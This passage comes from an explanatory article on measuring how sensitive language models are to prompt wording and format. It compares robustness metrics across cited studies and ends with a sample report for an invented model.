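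The same thesis shows that a model can be consistent without being accurate. On six items whose answers had varied a great deal under ordinary training, the model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template for four, but at least one of those answers was wrong. It is therefore useful to report the share of items that the model gets right under every template alongside the template scores, since consistently wrong answers don't raise that share.

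### Whether the choice of summary changes conclusions

Sclar and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how often this problem affects comparisons between real models. When one model beat another by at least 2 points under one format, the probability that it lost by at least 2 points under a different format was 0.141 for LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, and 0.140 for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B.

Many of these reversals were too large to be noise. In 76% of the reversals for the first pair and 47% for the second, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 items. For the first pair, roughly one clear win in nine became a significant loss under another format. Comparing these models on a single format was therefore usually safe, but not safe enough to publish without checking a few other formats. The published probabilities don't show whether a few outlier formats caused most of the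 reversals.

The choice of summary can also change whether a remedy appears to work. Cao and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-chat rewrite each prompt to better suit the model before answering. The gap between best and worst wording fell from 38.1 to 26.3 points and the SD from 13.3 to 8.7, so the model looks more robust by both measures. But its scores became more uniform by getting worse, with the average falling from 19.5% to 9.5% and the worst from 5.4% to 1.1%.

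They also combined the model's next-word probabilities from all eleven wordings, so that the answer was the same whichever wording the user wrote. This made the gap zero by design but took several times as much computation. Llama-2-70B-chat then scored 31.4%, slightly above its usual average of 29.2%, while Llama-2-13B-chat scored 17.3%, well below its usual 24.0%. A report that gave only the gap would show the same perfect result for both models.

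Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. All the robustness metrics they examined gave similar trends. They tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six benchmarks, using 24 configurations that combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, two temperatures and three noise settings, including no noise. Their main metric was the share of items with the same answer in all 24 configurations. The others were the standard deviation of each item's scores and the average relative drop in performance.

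Their result doesn't show that the spread and the IQR would agree, because all three metrics work at item level. The benchmarks also differ widely in difficulty, with average accuracies from 97% on film reviews to 45% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Almost any metric would rank such different benchmarks similarly. The choice of metric matters more for models like A and B, whose averages are only 0.018 apart.

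The same study gives good evidence for keeping the two levels separate. On GPQA, where answers were least consistent, none of the four settings had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Individual answers changed often, but the changes mostly cancelled out in the average. Some of this inconsistency may be generation noise, because both temperatures allow random variation.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency, and suggest that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately. Exceptions in their own results make this suggestion hard to accept when deciding whether a particular model is reliable. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by about 1 point in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of items and the smaller on 56%.

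A model can also be highly consistent but useless. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reprint scores from ToRR, an earlier benchmark of questions about tables that bases its robustness measure on each item's range of scores. On its financial questions, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest robustness score of 14 models, 0.63, but its accuracy was only 0.04.

### Robustness by task and type of change

A single robustness score may also average over very different kinds of prompt change. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested four model families on three datasets with correct answers and three that ask for opinions or values. For each question and each kind of change, they measured the share of prompt variants that produced the most common answer.

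| Change to the prompt | Questions with correct answers | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Opinion questions were less stable overall, but the difference was very small when only synonyms changed. Models also differed in which prompt changes affected them most. Kamal and colleagues therefore recommend reporting robustness for each combination of model, dataset and kind of prompt change, instead of one global score.

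An outlier also affects their averages. Changing the order of options accounts for nearly half of the total inconsistency in both columns, though it is only one of seven kinds of change. Without it, the averages rise to 0.910 and 0.863, and the difference between the two types of question shrinks from 6.2 to 4.6 points. The conclusion about opinion questions still holds, but the size of the effect depends on that one row.

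That row also needs checking. If a model gives the correct answer in 80% of variants, its consistency must be at least 0.80, so average consistency can't be lower than average accuracy. A figure of 0.485 therefore means the models got fewer than half of the questions right with the options reordered, which would be poor for instruction-tuned models on these benchmarks. If the comparison used the options' letters instead of their content, a model that correctly followed an answer to its new position would look inconsistent. Accuracy figures for the reordered questions would show whether the models were that inaccurate or the comparison used letters.

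### An intervention judged by the spread

*Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles* (Ngweta, Kate and colleagues, 2025) uses the spread to judge a remedy called Mixture of Formats. An ordinary prompt presents all its worked examples in the same format. Mixture of Formats gives each of five examples a different format and asks the model to rewrite each one in yet another, in the hope that the model will stop associating the format with the answer. The paper compares ten ordinary prompts with ten mixed ones on each task, using 1,000 items. The table gives the results for Llama-3-70B on the five tasks where the paper reports the lowest, average and highest scores.

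| Task | Ordinary: lowest, mean, highest | Spread | Mixed: lowest, mean, highest | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of stereotype, four classes | 0.811, 0.836, 0.860 | 0.049 | 0.880, 0.890, 0.900 | 0.020 |
| Stereotype detection | 0.139, 0.154, 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.712, 0.770, 0.795 | 0.083 |
| Relation between two sentences | 0.624, 0.800, 0.839 | 0.215 | 0.787, 0.821, 0.851 | 0.064 |
| Types of toxic tweet | 0.443, 0.600, 0.666 | 0.223 | 0.479, 0.593, 0.639 | 0.160 |
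| Counting words with a given letter | 0.472, 0.496, 0.507 | 0.035 | 0.475, 0.492, 0.512 | 0.037 |

The spread does not reflect the largest improvement in the table. On stereotype detection, the average rose from 0.154 to 0.770, but the spread changed by less than 1 point. Ngweta and colleagues also report the averages and extremes, so a careful reader can see the improvement.

On the task of judging the relation between two sentences, the spread fell from 0.215 with ordinary prompts to 0.064 with mixed prompts. One or two bad formats produced most of the original spread, much as in model A. The mean with ordinary prompts was 0.800, close to the highest score of 0.839, and the eight formats between the lowest and highest must have averaged about 0.817. The ten mixed prompts were new combinations of formats, so the improvement may come from the method or from not drawing another bad case.

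The paper doesn't report individual scores for the ten prompts, so the SD and IQR can't be calculated exactly, but the lowest, mean and highest scores limit what they could be. On this task, the SD must have fallen, from between 0.062 and 0.083 with ordinary prompts to between 0.015 and 0.032 with mixed ones. The IQR could have been anywhere from 0 to 0.088 with ordinary prompts and from 0 to 0.064 with mixed ones, so we can't tell whether the method made typical formats more alike or only removed a rare failure. Publishing all ten scores for each task would have answered this question.

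### A report for model A

A researcher could publish the report below about A if the product is for users who write their own instructions. All its details, like the scores, are invented. The plot, which has one dot for each template, comes first because it shows the pattern at a glance.

```
Score   Templates
0.83    ●
0.82    ●●
0.81    ●●●
0.80    ●●●
0.79    ●
0.78    ●
        (no scores from 0.36 to 0.77)
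0.35    ●
```

| Part of the report | Model A |
|---|---|
| Required score | 0.70, set before testing |
| Templates | 12, drawn at random from 300 instructions that people wrote independently; two reviewers checked their meaning before scoring |
| Items | 250, the same for every template, with one answer each at temperature zero |
| Scorer | Accepts the option's label or its full text as the final answer; agreed with hand marking on 148 of 150 outputs from the best, a middle and the worst template |
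| Median | 0.805 |
| IQR | 0.02, from the medians of the lower and upper halves |
| Minimum | 0.35 |
| Spread | 0.48; about 0.46 on held-out items (95% interval 0.39 to 0.52) |
| Templates below 0.70 | 1 of 12 (95% interval 0.2% to 38%) |
| Items right under every template | 22%; 44% without the worst template |
| Worst template | Puts the options on one line with Roman numerals. All 250 outputs gave a clear answer, and 162 were wrong. A second scorer gave the same result. With letters instead of numerals, the template scored 0.80 |

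The held-out spread is slightly smaller than the measured one because the top score of 0.83 is partly due to luck. A's ordinary templates average about 0.81, which is 0.46 above the worst. The interval reflects only the choice of items, not the choice of templates, and a different set of twelve templates might not include the bad one.

The last row is the most useful to a developer because it identifies a feature to avoid. A developer running a public product can count how many users' prompts contain Roman numerals, and could convert the numerals to letters before the prompts reach the model. The researcher leaves the repaired template out of the twelve, having written it after seeing the scores. Adding it would lower the apparent failure rate from 1 in 12 to 1 in 13 even though the model hadn't changed.

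The researcher should also publish the templates, the full outputs and a file showing whether each answer was right. For A, that file has only 3,000 entries, one for each item under each template. Anyone could use it to calculate a measure that the report leaves out, apply a different required score, or compare A with another model on each template.
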